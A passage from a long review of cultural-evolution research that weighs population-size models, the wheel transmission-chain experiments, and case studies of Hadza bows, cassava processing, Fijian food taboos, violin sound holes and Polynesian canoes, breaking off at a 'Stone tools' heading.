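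Ten societies are a small sample, but Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern among 40 farming and herding groups in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*. However, Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and these two were the only ones that supported an effect of population size. Four of the others linked complex toolkits only to environmental risk, the idea being that people build more elaborate and effective tools where failing to get food would be more dangerous. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) argues that all the data on hunter-gatherers favour this explanation and that Henrich's model works only with implausibly high levels of skill.

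Henrich and colleagues dispute the count of negative studies, saying that several used the same or very similar data and that one contained no test at all. Their main complaint is that these studies counted the wrong people, since N is the number of learners who share information, which may be far greater than the number in one community. One data set treated nine groups of Shoshone, in the western United States, as separate cases, although Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together and met for yearly rituals. Three other groups in the data set, the Hupa, Karok and Yurok, shared a shell currency.

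This is a fair objection to those studies, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can always suppose that a small group with a large toolkit had contact with neighbours. A convincing test would measure contact independently, as the Oceanic study did in a rough way. Neither of the two supportive studies controlled for specialisation, though, and larger societies tend to have more specialists. Someone who makes only canoes gets more practice at it, so the toolkit can grow more complex even though fewer people are learning each craft. According to the model in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, splitting into guilds may let a population hold more skills in total while making them easier to lose.

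### Group size in the laboratory

Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) showed groups how to make a simple tool that earned a low reward and a complex tool that earned a high one. Small groups were much more likely than large ones to switch to the simple tool and permanently lose the ability to make the complex one. Henrich and colleagues, who describe this result, cite two more experiments in which larger groups did better, on tasks ranging from tying knots to solving jigsaw puzzles. Participants could see others' scores and choose whom to copy. They did not always copy the best person, so the effect of group size doesn't depend on perfect selection.

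Caldwell and Millen (2010) found no effect of group size on skill. Henrich and colleagues favour the explanation that the task was too easy. Someone who can nearly master a task alone has little to gain from seeing nine more attempts. In *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales*, Derex and Brand advise experimenters to give larger groups harder tasks, because otherwise the groups will stop improving before the experiment ends. The easy-task explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. A better test would give groups of several sizes both an easy and a hard version of the same task.

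How well a group seems to do also depends on what it is compared with. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, had 570 people combine items to discover new ones. Some worked in groups of two or four and could learn from one another throughout. Some formed chains of four, with each person inheriting from the one before. Others worked alone, either in one long session or in four sessions on separate days, which gave each of them as much total time as a whole chain. Those who worked alone over four days did best.

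Derex, Edmiston and colleagues point to several disadvantages of learning from others. Members of a group may spend their time solving the same problem, and a person in a chain inherits only part of what the previous person found out. A lone learner loses only what she forgets, and she gets faster with practice. So four people achieve less than one person given four times as long, at least on a task that one person can finish in under two hours. This doesn't tell us about developing a kayak over several lifetimes, since no one person can work that long.

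### When less contact works better

In Derex and Boyd's (2016) experiment, partly connected groups accumulated more than fully connected ones, even though full connection gives the largest N if N is the number of people who share information. A likely reason is that when all the members can see the current best solution, they copy it and stop pursuing alternatives. Separate subgroups keep exploring different solutions, which they can combine when they meet. Similarly, many of Miu and Morgan's simulated populations settled on one set of choices although better sets existed.

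*Greater than the sum of its parts?* models this on a larger scale. Several populations accumulate innovations separately, then migrants bring them into contact, and their innovations combine to produce new ones. In this model, small changes in population size have disproportionately large effects on the number of cultural traits. In Henrich's formula, by contrast, each doubling of the population adds the same modest amount, 0.69b, to the change in skill. How much a larger population helps therefore depends on whether the extra people only add attempts at one skill or also contribute innovations that others can combine with their own.

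The pattern of contact can also change a population's effective size. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* uses a measure from population genetics that reflects how strongly chance affects a trait. By this measure, a population's effective size is much smaller than its headcount if many learners copy one person. Networks dominated by a few highly connected people also tend to have a smaller effective size, while networks of close-knit clusters with occasional long-distance links tend to have a larger one. This suggests that copying the best has a drawback that Henrich's formula leaves out. If everyone in a community learns from one master, the community may lose whatever the other masters knew.

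### What numbers cannot replace

In Henrich's model, a larger population can make up for a good deal of inaccurate copying, but the number of learners needed rises steeply as copying gets less accurate. A skill with a ratio of 20 would need about 272 million learners. At that point it would be far easier to find a way to make the skill simpler to copy.

A larger population can't make up for a lack of variation. If b is zero, everyone is equally skilled, there is no better person to copy, and each generation falls short of the last by a, whether the population is ten or ten million. A larger population also can't make up for variation that never produces an improvement, as with the bowyer's copies.

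A larger population can make up for poor judgement about whom to copy, as long as learners don't all make the same mistake. If nine learners in ten copy somebody at random and the tenth copies the best person, a population ten times larger can compensate. But if a food poisons people slowly, everyone may misjudge it in the same way, and a larger population would only mean more people eating it. The experiments avoided this problem by showing participants one another's scores. Outside the laboratory, if a million people all copied the best-looking bow, their bows would look better but would shoot farther only by luck.

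## Did people in the wheel experiments understand what they improved?

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment in which volunteers improved a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. The volunteers received an exact measure of how well each design worked, and the researchers then tested whether the volunteers knew what made the wheel fast. Four later studies used much the same wheel, and their authors disagree about whether people understood what they had improved.

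### How the wheel works

The wheel has four spokes at right angles and rolls along a pair of rails on a thin axle. Each spoke carries a weight of about 100 grams that can be set at 12 positions between 6.5 cm and 37.3 cm from the centre, so there are 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. The task is to find one that covers a metre of track as quickly as possible, and the time depends on two quantities.

One is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set the wheel spinning. Each piece of the wheel contributes its mass m multiplied by the square of its distance r from the axis:

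I = Σ m r².

A weight's inertia grows with the square of its distance from the axle, so a weight at the outermost position adds about 33 times as much inertia as one at the innermost. Moving the weights inward therefore makes the wheel spin up faster.

The other quantity is the position of the centre of mass, the point where the wheel balances. If all four weights are equally far out, this point is on the axle. Suppose the track slopes down to the right, and the top and right weights are farther out than the other two. The centre of mass then starts above and to the right of the axle, and helps turn the wheel as it falls. If the centre of mass starts on the upper left instead, the wheel tends to turn the wrong way and climb the rails.

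Moving a weight outward to shift the centre of mass also increases the inertia, so the best wheels are a compromise. In one good solution, three weights are close to the axle and the top one is a little farther out. Someone who knew only about inertia would move all four weights in and get a good wheel, but not the best one.

### Faster wheels, the same scores

The 2019 experiment used 14 transmission chains, in which each participant inherits material from the previous one and passes material to the next. Each chain had five French university students, and each student had five trials. In each trial, the student set the positions of the weights with sliders on a computer, an experimenter arranged the real wheel to match and released it, and the computer displayed its speed. Each student's last two designs and their speeds were passed to the next student in the chain. The students knew this,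 and part of their pay depended on how well their successor did.

Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* gives the wheels' average speed as 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation and 145.7 in the fifth, compared with 154 for the best possible wheel. The time to cover a metre therefore fell from about 29 seconds to 25.

After the five trials, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. The possible answers were "wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference". The first students in the chains got 4.60 right on average, and the fifth students got 4.47. Random guessing among the three answers would give an average of 3.33.

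The students had some idea of why the wheel worked. They beat random guessing, and they didn't arrange the weights at random. In most of their wheels the centre of mass was either on the axle or to its upper right, where it helps. Derex therefore went too far when he told Scientific American, "They had no clue about why it works." In their paper, he and his coauthors accepted that such intuitions had certainly sped up the improvement, but they couldn't tell whether the intuitions came from an inborn feel for physics, from experience with similar objects or from school.

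Every student, including the first in each chain, took the test after five trials with the wheel. The flat scores therefore suggest that later students understood no more than the first ones, although they had inherited better wheels. Students may still have learned something from the trials. The average change in score was −0.04 per generation, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.25, so the data are compatible with a rise of about one point over the whole chain or a slightly larger fall.

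The chains also relied on a good deal of individual learning. Each student passed on their last two wheels, whether or not those were the best, so improvements survived only if students noticed which changes had worked and kept them. No student worked through all 25 trials alone, so the experiment can't show that a chain does better than one persistent person, and it demonstrates cumulative culture only in the weak sense.

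### What happened when students passed on theories

The students may have understood more than they could pass on by handing over two wheels. To find out whether explanations would help, Derex and his coauthors ran another 14 chains in which each student also wrote a theory for the next student. The theory had to begin "The wheel covers the distance faster when…" and stay under 340 characters.

The wheels in these chains improved at about the same rate as before. Understanding again changed little, though the last students scored slightly higher than those who had inherited only wheels. The theories didn't help more partly because most of them weren't very good. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a theory that covered only inertia, 17 only the centre of mass, 18 neither, and six both.

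The theories did affect what people tried. Those who had read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, while those who had read about the centre of mass built lopsided ones, with the top and right weights far out. Each group did better than students without a theory when tested on the quantity it had read about, but worse on the other, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

This might have happened because the theory made students ignore everything else, or because they never built the wheels that would have taught them about the other quantity. In the chains without theories, some students had happened to build only balanced wheels, and they too understood inertia better than the centre of mass. Students who had built only unbalanced wheels understood the centre of mass better. So the gap in students' knowledge probably came from the wheels they had tried, and an inherited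 theory mattered because it influenced which wheels they tried.

### A different test in Lyon

When the 2019 results appeared, the psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon were writing a paper on how much human technology depends on understanding the physical world. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* recounts that they admired the experiment but found that it contradicted their view. A couple of weeks later they noticed that, oddly, "no difference" was never the right answer on the test.

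Students might reasonably have expected each of the three answers to be right about a third of the time. If so, they would have chosen the one that was always wrong about a third of the time, and even a student who understood the wheel perfectly would then have scored only about 6.7 out of 10.

This can't fully explain the flat scores, because it would have lowered the scores of the first students as well as the last. But it would also have shrunk any increase by about a third, making a small increase harder to detect. The "no difference" option was useful, too, because a student who knows about inertia but not about the centre of mass should expect two wheels with the same inertia to be equally fast, and the option lets her say so. She would score 5 out of 10. Without the option, she would have to guess on the other five pairs and would score about 7.5, which would make her look much more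 knowledgeable even though she knows the same thing.

In November 2019 a member of the Lyon team built a copy of the apparatus, with a steel axle in place of the wooden one. The team wrote two new tests of 24 questions, each with four possible answers and no "no difference". They also added a control group of people who took the tests without having used the wheel. In the results, which they published in 2021, understanding increased over the generations as the wheels got faster. (The file of reviewers' reports and replies that accompanies the paper runs to 177 pages.)

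Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, report a further finding from Lyon. People who had used the wheel understood it better than people who hadn't, even if they had received nothing from a predecessor. Five trials seem to have taught them something. The 2019 experiment could not detect this because it tested only people who had used the wheel.

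Osiurak's team takes the joint rise of speed and understanding as evidence for technical reasoning, the ability to reason, often without words, about the physical properties of objects and to transfer what is learnt to new cases. On this reading, people built faster wheels because they understood them better. But faster wheels could also have led to better understanding, because someone who inherits two fast, compact wheels may work out from them why compactness matters. Probably both happened, and measuring speed and understanding together at the end of each person's trials can't show how much each effect contributed.

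### Copying from damaged information

People who understand a design should be able to repair a bad copy of it. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* by giving participants only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. The wheels still improved over the generations, participants' understanding of them increased, and the designs became more alike.

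The usual explanation for why designs stay similar over generations is that people copy them accurately. Osiurak and colleagues propose that people can also reconstruct a design by reasoning about it and using only the relevant information, whether that came from someone else or from their own trials. Two people with different partial information could then arrive at nearly the same wheel. This fits Miu and Morgan's simulations, in which agents that reasoned about inherited choices repaired some of the damage from copying errors.

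However, people might also converge without such reasoning. All the participants were trying to make the same wheel faster, and anyone who keeps whatever runs faster will tend to move toward the fastest designs. These designs resemble one another because the same physics determines their speed. The rise in understanding still makes the proposal more credible than convergence alone would. A sharper test would be to hide the speeds from participants and ask them to restore a damaged design. If they still converged on good wheels, trial and error could not be the reason.

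### Better theories in Gothenburg

Högberg and colleagues reran the experiment at the University of Gothenburg to try to find out which team was right. They recruited 90 people, mostly students, and divided them into 18 chains of five. Everyone except the last person in a chain passed on a written theory along with two wheels. Six chains followed much the same procedure as in 2019. In another six, the experimenter stopped each participant twice to ask about the reasoning behind the design. In the remaining six, participants passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two.

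The wheels got faster in all three groups, by about 0.87 metres per hour per trial, and neither change to the procedure seems to have made much difference. One possible reason passing on the best wheels didn't help is that people with five trials and a record of their results have already done some selecting by the end, so their last two wheels may often be close to their best.

The absolute speeds can't be compared between cities because the top speed was 154 metres per hour in Lille, 210 in Gothenburg and 230 in Lyon. A speed close to the maximum in Lille would have been mediocre in Lyon.

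Högberg and colleagues tested understanding with the ten pairs of wheels from 2019, without the "no difference" option. They also scored the written theories from 0 to 4, with up to two points each for inertia and the centre of mass. The theories improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations. They got worse in the fifth, which Högberg and colleagues attributed to a lack of motivation, since these participants knew that nobody would use what they wrote. Better theories were also associated with faster wheels. Scores on the ten pairs rose only slightly and were not related to the speed of a participant's wheels or the quality of the theory.

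Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. The complaint is reasonable, since a bowyer might know how to improve the bow in his hands and still do badly at judging drawings of two bows he had never shot. If people's theories improve but their predictions don't, at least one of the measures is flawed.

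But the theories may be the worse measure. Every participant in Gothenburg after the first generation inherited someone else's theory. A participant could repeat that theory, add one detail and score higher than its author without understanding it. The theories would then improve in the same way as the wheels, through small additions to something inherited. And because both the theories and the wheels improved along the chain, good theories would be correlated with fast wheels even if neither affected the other. Högberg and colleagues say that their results demonstrate an understanding of the wheel's causality, but their evidence would be stronger if some chains had inherited wheels without theories, as in 2019.

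Their data are also a partial check on the complaint from Lyon. Removing the "no difference" option while keeping the same ten pairs did not raise scores much, so the option was probably not the main reason the 2019 scores stayed flat. The Lyon tests also had more questions, which makes a test more sensitive, and the questions were new.

### Right and wrong theories both persist

If people tend to repeat whatever theory they inherit, what they write is poor evidence of what they have worked out for themselves. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues measured this tendency directly in a 2025 study, *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*. They recruited 200 people from universities in Lille and gave them theories that earlier participants had written.

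Each participant first chose a wheel and wrote down a theory before seeing anything roll. Then 40 of them received nothing, and the others received one of four theories, with 40 people for each:

- The correct theory said that all the weights should be close to the axis except the top one, which should be a bit farther away.
- The inertia theory said only that the weights should be close to the axis.
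- The centre-of-mass theory said that the top and right weights should be farther out than the bottom and left ones.
- The misleading theory said that the horizontal weights should be closer to the axis than the vertical ones.

After that, everyone had five trials with exact feedback and a final wheel for triple pay, and then wrote a theory again. The researchers also paid for accurate theories, so nobody had a financial reason to repeat a bad one.

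| Theory | Wrote it at the end after receiving it | Wrote it at the end after receiving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45% | 0% |
| Inertia only | 63% | 43% |
| Centre of mass only | 45% | 18% |
| Misleading | 30% | 0% |

Receiving a theory made people more likely to hold it at the end, whether it was right or wrong. The evidence is weakest for the inertia theory, which many people found on their own. People's wheels showed the same pattern as the theories they stated: 40% of those given the misleading theory finished with a wheel that matched it, compared with 13% of those given nothing. Still, most people who received the misleading theory did not repeat it at the end.

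The theories changed which wheels people tried but not how many. In five trials, people without a theory tried an average of 4.75 different wheels, and the other groups tried about as many. Those with the misleading theory mostly varied the distance of the weights while keeping the wheel balanced, so they seldom built a wheel from which they could have learned that the centre of mass matters. As long as they could improve the wheel in this way, they had little reason to give up the theory.

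All the groups improved over their trials, even the people given the misleading theory. Their final wheels did about as well as those of people who had received nothing. So people can improve a design while holding a wrong idea of what makes it good. But the theory was only mildly misleading, since keeping the horizontal weights close to the axis does reduce the wheel's inertia. A theory that told people to push all the weights outward would have been a harder test.

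The experiment is also good evidence that understanding helps, because people who received the correct theory or the inertia theory built faster wheels than people who received no theory. This helps explain why theories seemed to make no difference to speed in the 2019 chains. Only six of the 56 theories inherited there covered both quantities, and about a third covered neither, so on average people inherited little understanding.

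Many of the 40 people who received nothing still learned half of how the wheel works through a short period of individual learning. Before seeing the wheel roll, 4 of them wrote an inertia theory, and after their trials 17 did. None wrote the full theory, which combines inertia and the centre of mass, either before or after.

### How far the result reaches

*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes the 2019 finding as cumulative culture without "accurate causal understanding", which leaves open that people had an inaccurate one. Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, made the same point to Scientific American. He called the experiment flawlessly executed, but said that an imperfect understanding of technology is still an understanding, and that learners don't tinker at random. The results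 therefore support the claim that nobody needs to understand the finished design, but provide little evidence about whether people could have improved it with no understanding at all.

The paper on trade-offs adds, citing another experiment, that cumulative culture needs only selective copying of successful solutions. The wheel experiments don't support this, because their participants also made their own changes, in sensible directions, and compared the results. To find out how much the participants' hunches contributed, researchers would need to run the same chains with random changes.

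The dispute is partly about what "understanding" means. A person can have a feel for where to put the weights without being able to explain it, and technical reasoning is supposed to work largely without words. Asking people to write down a theory would not reveal such a feel. Asking them to choose between two pictures might, unless the feel depends on having just seen their own wheel roll. Most of these tests were designed to detect a more demanding causal understanding, the kind that lets someone predict the effect of a change. Few participants had much of that, but more of them may have had enough of a feel to know which slider to move next.

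Critics also object that the wheel is too simple to stand for a bow or a kayak. Derex and his coauthors reply that its simplicity makes their test conservative. If students can't work out a device with two relevant quantities after watching it roll, they are even less likely to work out a bow, in which many more quantities interact. Derex and his coauthors also argue that people facing a real technology would be less certain than the participants were, and so would rely even more on theories inherited from others.

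The reply is convincing about understanding, since real technology is harder to understand than the wheel. It is less convincing as a defence of selection, because the wheel is also easier to improve without understanding. Someone who moves one weight and watches the speed will often learn something useful. If twenty parts had to fit together, most such changes might do harm, and a person without any understanding might make no progress.

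Boyd told Scientific American that an earlier computer experiment supports the case for culture. In 2015 he and Derex had people build virtual totem poles, which required making tools to make other tools. People with access to others' work outdid people working alone, and their advantage grew as the task became more complicated. This supports the view that social learning matters more as technology gets harder, but it doesn't show whether the people who did well understood what they had taken from others.

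The feedback raises the same difficulty. A computer timed every run, so participants could trust a small difference between two wheels. Derex and colleagues call this conservative as well, since noisy results would make it harder to notice that an inherited theory is wrong. But noisy results would also make it harder to keep the right changes. A hunter's shot may fall short because of the wind, the arrow or his tired arms rather than the bow, and if he blames the bow too often he will throw away improvements. Some idea of why a design should work might be more useful in such conditions than it was in Lille.

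The participants were nearly all university students or staff. Högberg and colleagues think physics lessons had given them ideas about the wheel, so the results may apply more to educated Westerners than to people in the Stone Age. In the 2019 experiment, a background in physics or engineering made no difference to the test scores, and Rachel Kendal of Durham University remarked in a commentary that even such students didn't find the wheel intuitive. However, that experiment compared students with more physics to students with less. Derex and his coauthors themselves called for studies in other cultures, to see whether people everywhere share the hunches that guided the students.

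People in Gothenburg also chose their designs on a screen and never touched the wheel. Some were surprised to discover that there was a real wheel in the room. Högberg and colleagues think that people learn things by handling an object that they can't learn by moving sliders. If so, the experiments may underestimate how well toolmakers come to understand their tools, since a toolmaker feels how the wood bends as he works it. A version in which participants place the weights themselves would be easy to run and would show whether handling the wheel matters.

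No participant could add a part to any of these wheels or use a new material. Högberg and colleagues observe that an experiment that leaves no room for invention can't test for it. Derex (2021), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, similarly argues that not just any accumulation will lead to culture like ours, which he thinks depends on gradually exploiting natural phenomena. The wheel's design already determined which phenomena it used, and the students only had to adjust it. The Inuit bowyers' sinew backing was a different kind of step, because somebody had to add a new material to the bow before anyone could adjust how tightly to lash it.

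## Do the makers of traditional technologies understand them?

The students in the wheel experiments had five trials with an unfamiliar object. Hadza men in north-central Tanzania have been making and shooting bows since they were small boys, so they have had far more chance to learn how bows work. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), more than 95% of Hadza men own a bow. Boys as young as three start making their own by copying their elders, and hunters use bows to get most of the meat in the Hadza diet.

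### Why a bow is hard to design

A spear-thrower and a bow both use leverage, but as Derex points out, a bow also stores energy in bent material and then releases it. The stored energy is roughly

E = ½ F (L − h).

F is the draw weight, the force it takes to hold the string at full draw. L is the distance from the bow to the string at full draw, and h is the brace height, the same distance when nobody is pulling the string. Suppose F is 300 newtons, fairly typical of Hadza bows, L is 65 cm and h is 15 cm. The bow then stores 75 joules. Raising the brace height to 20 cm, with the same F and L, reduces this to 67.5 joules and slows the arrow by about 5%.

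A bowyer who wants faster arrows can increase the draw weight. Making the limbs twice as wide doubles the draw weight, and so does making them only 26% thicker, because a limb's stiffness grows with the cube of its thickness. But a thicker limb stretches more on its outer surface when it bends, so it breaks more easily. A wider limb is heavier, so more of the energy goes into moving it instead of the arrow. Lengthening the bow makes it bend less sharply, but also lowers the draw weight and makes the bow awkward to carry through the bush.

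The arrow must also match the bow in size and stiffness, or the shot will be inaccurate and waste energy, according to a researcher quoted in *Arrow heads at Obi-Rakhmat (Uzbekistan) 80 ka ago?* So a bowyer who doubles the draw weight may need new arrows before he can tell whether the change was a good one. But many other technologies consist of parts that people can test and change separately, as *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes* says of technology in general.

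The website Becoming Human lists five dimensions that affect how a bow performs: length, width, cross section, taper and degree of recurve. Ten settings for each would give 100,000 possible bows, and a bowyer who made one a week would need more than 1,900 years to try them all. Nobody would search that way, because adjusting a fairly good bow is much easier than designing one from nothing.

### What Hadza bowyers know

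*The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology* (Harris, Boyd and Wood, 2021) tested whether Hadza bowyers understand these trade-offs. Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 bowyers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked each man to predict how a small change to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. For example, they asked whether a higher draw weight would make the arrow go faster, slower or no differently, and they asked the same about a greater brace height. By the formula above, a higher draw weight makes the arrow go faster and a greater brace height makes it go slower, if everything else stays the same.

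The researchers compared the answers with experimental and engineering research on bows. The bowyers understood some of the trade-offs but missed others, including some that affect how much energy a bow can store. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. Earlier reports had described certain Hadza as experts, but no bowyer in the study knew significantly more than the rest, and the researchers found no statistical evidence that older men knew more than younger ones.

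The study didn't detect greater knowledge among older men, although a man of 70 has made and broken many more bows than a man of 20. If decades of practice don't teach people the trade-offs, understanding is unlikely to build up through use alone. But with a sample of only 64 people, a correlation between age and knowledge would have to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so older men may still know somewhat more.

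The study is strong evidence that people can make good bows, and teach others to make them, without fully understanding them. It is weaker evidence about how the bow developed, because the researchers interviewed people who make an established design, not people who were changing it. A bowyer who knows only that a stronger pull sends the arrow faster already knows one useful way to change the design, and he can learn from broken bows when he has gone too far. Harris told ASU News that the cognitive and cultural accounts need not exclude each other, and that the bowyers probably did understand some key features of their weapons.

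Custom also complicates the argument for selection. If Hadza men choose a dimension because it is customary, the custom may preserve an old improvement or a habit that never improved anything. Crediting selection with a feature requires evidence that bows shoot better with it, not just evidence that the makers don't understand it.

Gärdenfors and Lombard (2018), in *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, start from the weapons instead. They distinguish seven grades of causal thinking and analyse which kinds various weapons require, from stabbing spears to bows with poisoned arrows. Hunting with a bow surely takes some grasp of cause and effect, since the hunter has to know that pulling the string back will drive the arrow forward. The Hadza results are a reason not to infer much more than that from the weapon, because an engineer can find trade-offs in a bow that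 its maker never thought about.

### Cassava

Henrich's best-known example of a practice that people follow without knowing why it works is cassava processing, which he describes in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Cassava, also called manioc, is a starchy root, and some varieties contain a poisonous amount of cyanide, whose harm may take years to appear. The Tukanoans of the Amazon make it safe through a long series of steps that take up about a quarter of a woman's day. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at each stage and found that it dropped every time.

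Once the Tukanoans have boiled the cassava, it no longer tastes bitter or makes anyone violently sick. But it still contains a little cyanide, which can cause goitre (a swollen neck) or nerve damage over a long period. Letting the cassava sit for a few days removes the rest. Henrich argues that the Tukanoans could hardly have discovered the purpose of this step from experience. Because the method works, they rarely if ever see a case of poisoning, and if they did see swollen necks, they would have little reason to suspect the cassava. On his view, a clever cook who relied on taste would skip this step and slowly poison her family. He concludes that evolution has favoured people who often trust inherited practices over their own judgement.

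Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, suggest that a Tukanoan woman making bread would have a good reason not to skip the waiting. They emailed Dufour to ask whether it affects the taste. She replied that it improves the fermentation, giving the bread a sourdough taste and a more bread-like texture, which the Tukanoans prefer. People often commented on how well a particular woman made her bread. The early steps take real effort but have obvious benefits, and the last step takes only time.

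This is a serious objection to the claim that the Tukanoans copy blindly. It doesn't show that they understand what the waiting does to the cyanide, and nobody in the dispute claims that they do. If Mercier and Morin are right, simple judgements of taste can keep the practice going, and removing the last cyanide is a fortunate side effect. That side effect could be more than luck if families who liked sour bread stayed healthier and more people copied them.

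Mercier and Morin acknowledge that the taste may itself come from custom. People who grow up eating sour bread learn to like it, so the Tukanoans could have started waiting for some other reason, or for no reason, and acquired the taste afterwards. Mercier and Morin suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from several cultures. If people who had never eaten cassava also preferred the bread from rested dough, taste could explain how the practice began as well as why it continues.

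A reader of their post brought up a case from the physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. The local people had always known that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. Then the harvest failed, and the government offered record prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate unprocessed roots from the fields. They had kept the rule without seeing the harm it prevented, much as Henrich would expect. Mercier replied that skipping the whole process seems to cause immediate symptoms, so people could have learned for themselves that raw cassava is dangerous. Henrich's argument mostly concerns the small residue of poison left by incomplete processing, and its danger is much harder for people to discover on their own.

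### Fijian food taboos

Many Fijian women avoid certain seafood while pregnant or breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, found that these taboos cover the most toxic marine species. They estimate that the taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding.

Some of the women's explanations are not medical, such as that a mother who eats shark will have a baby with skin like a shark's. *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, a comment on an internet forum, argues against taking this at face value. Parents tell children that a funny face will get stuck, although the real reason for the rule is that making faces is rude. Fijian women may likewise know that shark is bad for the baby and tell a more memorable story. The commenter had read only a review of Henrich's book, but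 the objection is fair. An interviewer could test it by asking women what they would want to know about a fish that no taboo covers. A woman who knows that the danger is poison should ask whether the fish ever makes people sick, while one who believes the story might ask what its skin is like.

Partial understanding would have been enough to start such a taboo. Fish poisoning often makes an adult ill within a day, so people can learn which species are risky without knowing about the toxin. Someone only had to add that pregnant women should be especially careful. The Tahitians have a similar taboo on "outside fish" that covers the sick as well as pregnant women, which suggests that somebody made the rule to protect vulnerable people. The supplement to the Fijian study, *Adaptive Taboos*, includes reports of pregnancy taboos on toxic marine species elsewhere in Fiji and Oceania. People on several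 islands may have reasoned their way to the same rule, or they may have inherited it from common ancestors.

Some of the Fijian women also reported avoiding land-animal meat and spices, though less often. Those foods contain no marine toxins, so a precise understanding of fish poisoning can't explain the whole set of taboos. General caution about food during pregnancy or copying other women's habits might explain it.

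### Violin sound holes

Researchers can interview living makers about what they know. The makers of old instruments can no longer explain why a design changed, but the instruments still show how it did. *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin* (Nia, Jain and colleagues, 2015) examines the sound holes of violins and their ancestors over several centuries. The team took measurements from technical drawings, X-rays and CAT scans, according to MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin*.

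Early instruments had round holes, which gradually became longer and thinner in later instruments until they reached the f-shape of the violin's. At the low frequency where the air inside the violin resonates, the sound depends mainly on the flow of air along the edge of the hole. The middle of a round hole contributes little, and a long thin hole has much more edge for the same area. The change from circles to f-holes roughly doubled how efficiently the instruments turned this resonance into sound. In the workshops of the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri families, the f-holes then grew about 30% longer over two centuries, and the power of the resonance rose by about 60%.

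Nia and colleagues compared the rate of these changes with the errors craftsmen make when copying an instrument by hand. They found the changes small enough to have begun as accidents, with people then favouring the more powerful instruments. This is plausible because, if a generation of makers lasts 25 years, growth of 30% over two centuries is about 3.3% per generation, or a little over 2 mm on a hole 7 cm long.

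But a maker who lengthened the holes on purpose, 2 mm at a time, would have left the same record. Slow change fits both explanations, though a sudden jump would have been evidence against accident. A better test would be to compare violins from one workshop. Accidental errors should make some holes longer than the pattern and others shorter, while a deliberate change should shift most of them in the same direction.

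It is also unclear how people could have selected such small improvements. A 60% increase in power is about 2 decibels, so the average gain per generation was about a quarter of a decibel, probably too little for a player to notice. Individual violins differed by more than that, and perhaps players noticed those differences. But players judged the whole instrument, and air resonance is only a small part of how a violin works, according to *Nicholas Makris*, MIT's profile of the study's senior author. Makers may also have lengthened the holes for their appearance.

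Owners have repaired and kept the violins they admired and let many others fall apart. If a maker built a dozen bad violins because of a theory about sound holes, few or none of them would be in a museum today. The surviving instruments therefore make progress look smoother than it probably was, and we can't learn from them how many bad ideas people had.

### Polynesian canoes

A bad canoe can drown its owner, so selection can be harsher on canoes than on violins. Rogers and Ehrlich (2008), in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, looked for signs of this harsher selection in Pacific canoes. (This is Deborah Rogers, not Alan Rogers, who invented the snerdwumps.) They compared functional features, such as hull design and how the outrigger is attached, with decorations such as carved figureheads and inlaid shell. The canoes came from Fiji and ten Polynesian island cultures, according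 to *Natural Selection Helped Indonesians Find the Perfect Canoe* (Bakalar 2008).

Over 2,500 to 3,000 years, the functional features of the canoes changed much more slowly than the decorations. Rogers and Ehrlich attribute the difference to natural selection. Most changes to a seaworthy hull make it worse, and people in worse canoes caught fewer fish, drowned more often or failed to settle new islands. A change to the figurehead presumably had no such effect.

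The argument uses decorations as a baseline for how fast canoes would change without selection. A year later, Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich (2009), in *Inferring population histories using cultural data*, cast doubt on that baseline. They described the decorative features as "probably subject to cultural selection for rapid divergence", which might happen if islanders wanted their canoes to look different from their neighbours'. In that case, decorations would have changed unusually fast, and hulls might seem to have changed slowly by comparison even if selection had not slowed them. They also found evidence of cultural exchange between islands. If builders borrowed good hull designs from their neighbours, hulls would have stayed similar even if nobody had drowned in a bad canoe.

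Even if selection did slow the changes to hulls, this wouldn't tell us how much the builders understood. A builder who knew exactly why an outrigger keeps a canoe upright would be reluctant to change it, and so would one who knew only that earlier canoes with the same design had returned safely. The comparison is also better evidence of why people kept good hulls than of how they first made them. Canoes that failed at sea usually left no trace, and people with clever theories may have built some of them.

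### Stone tools

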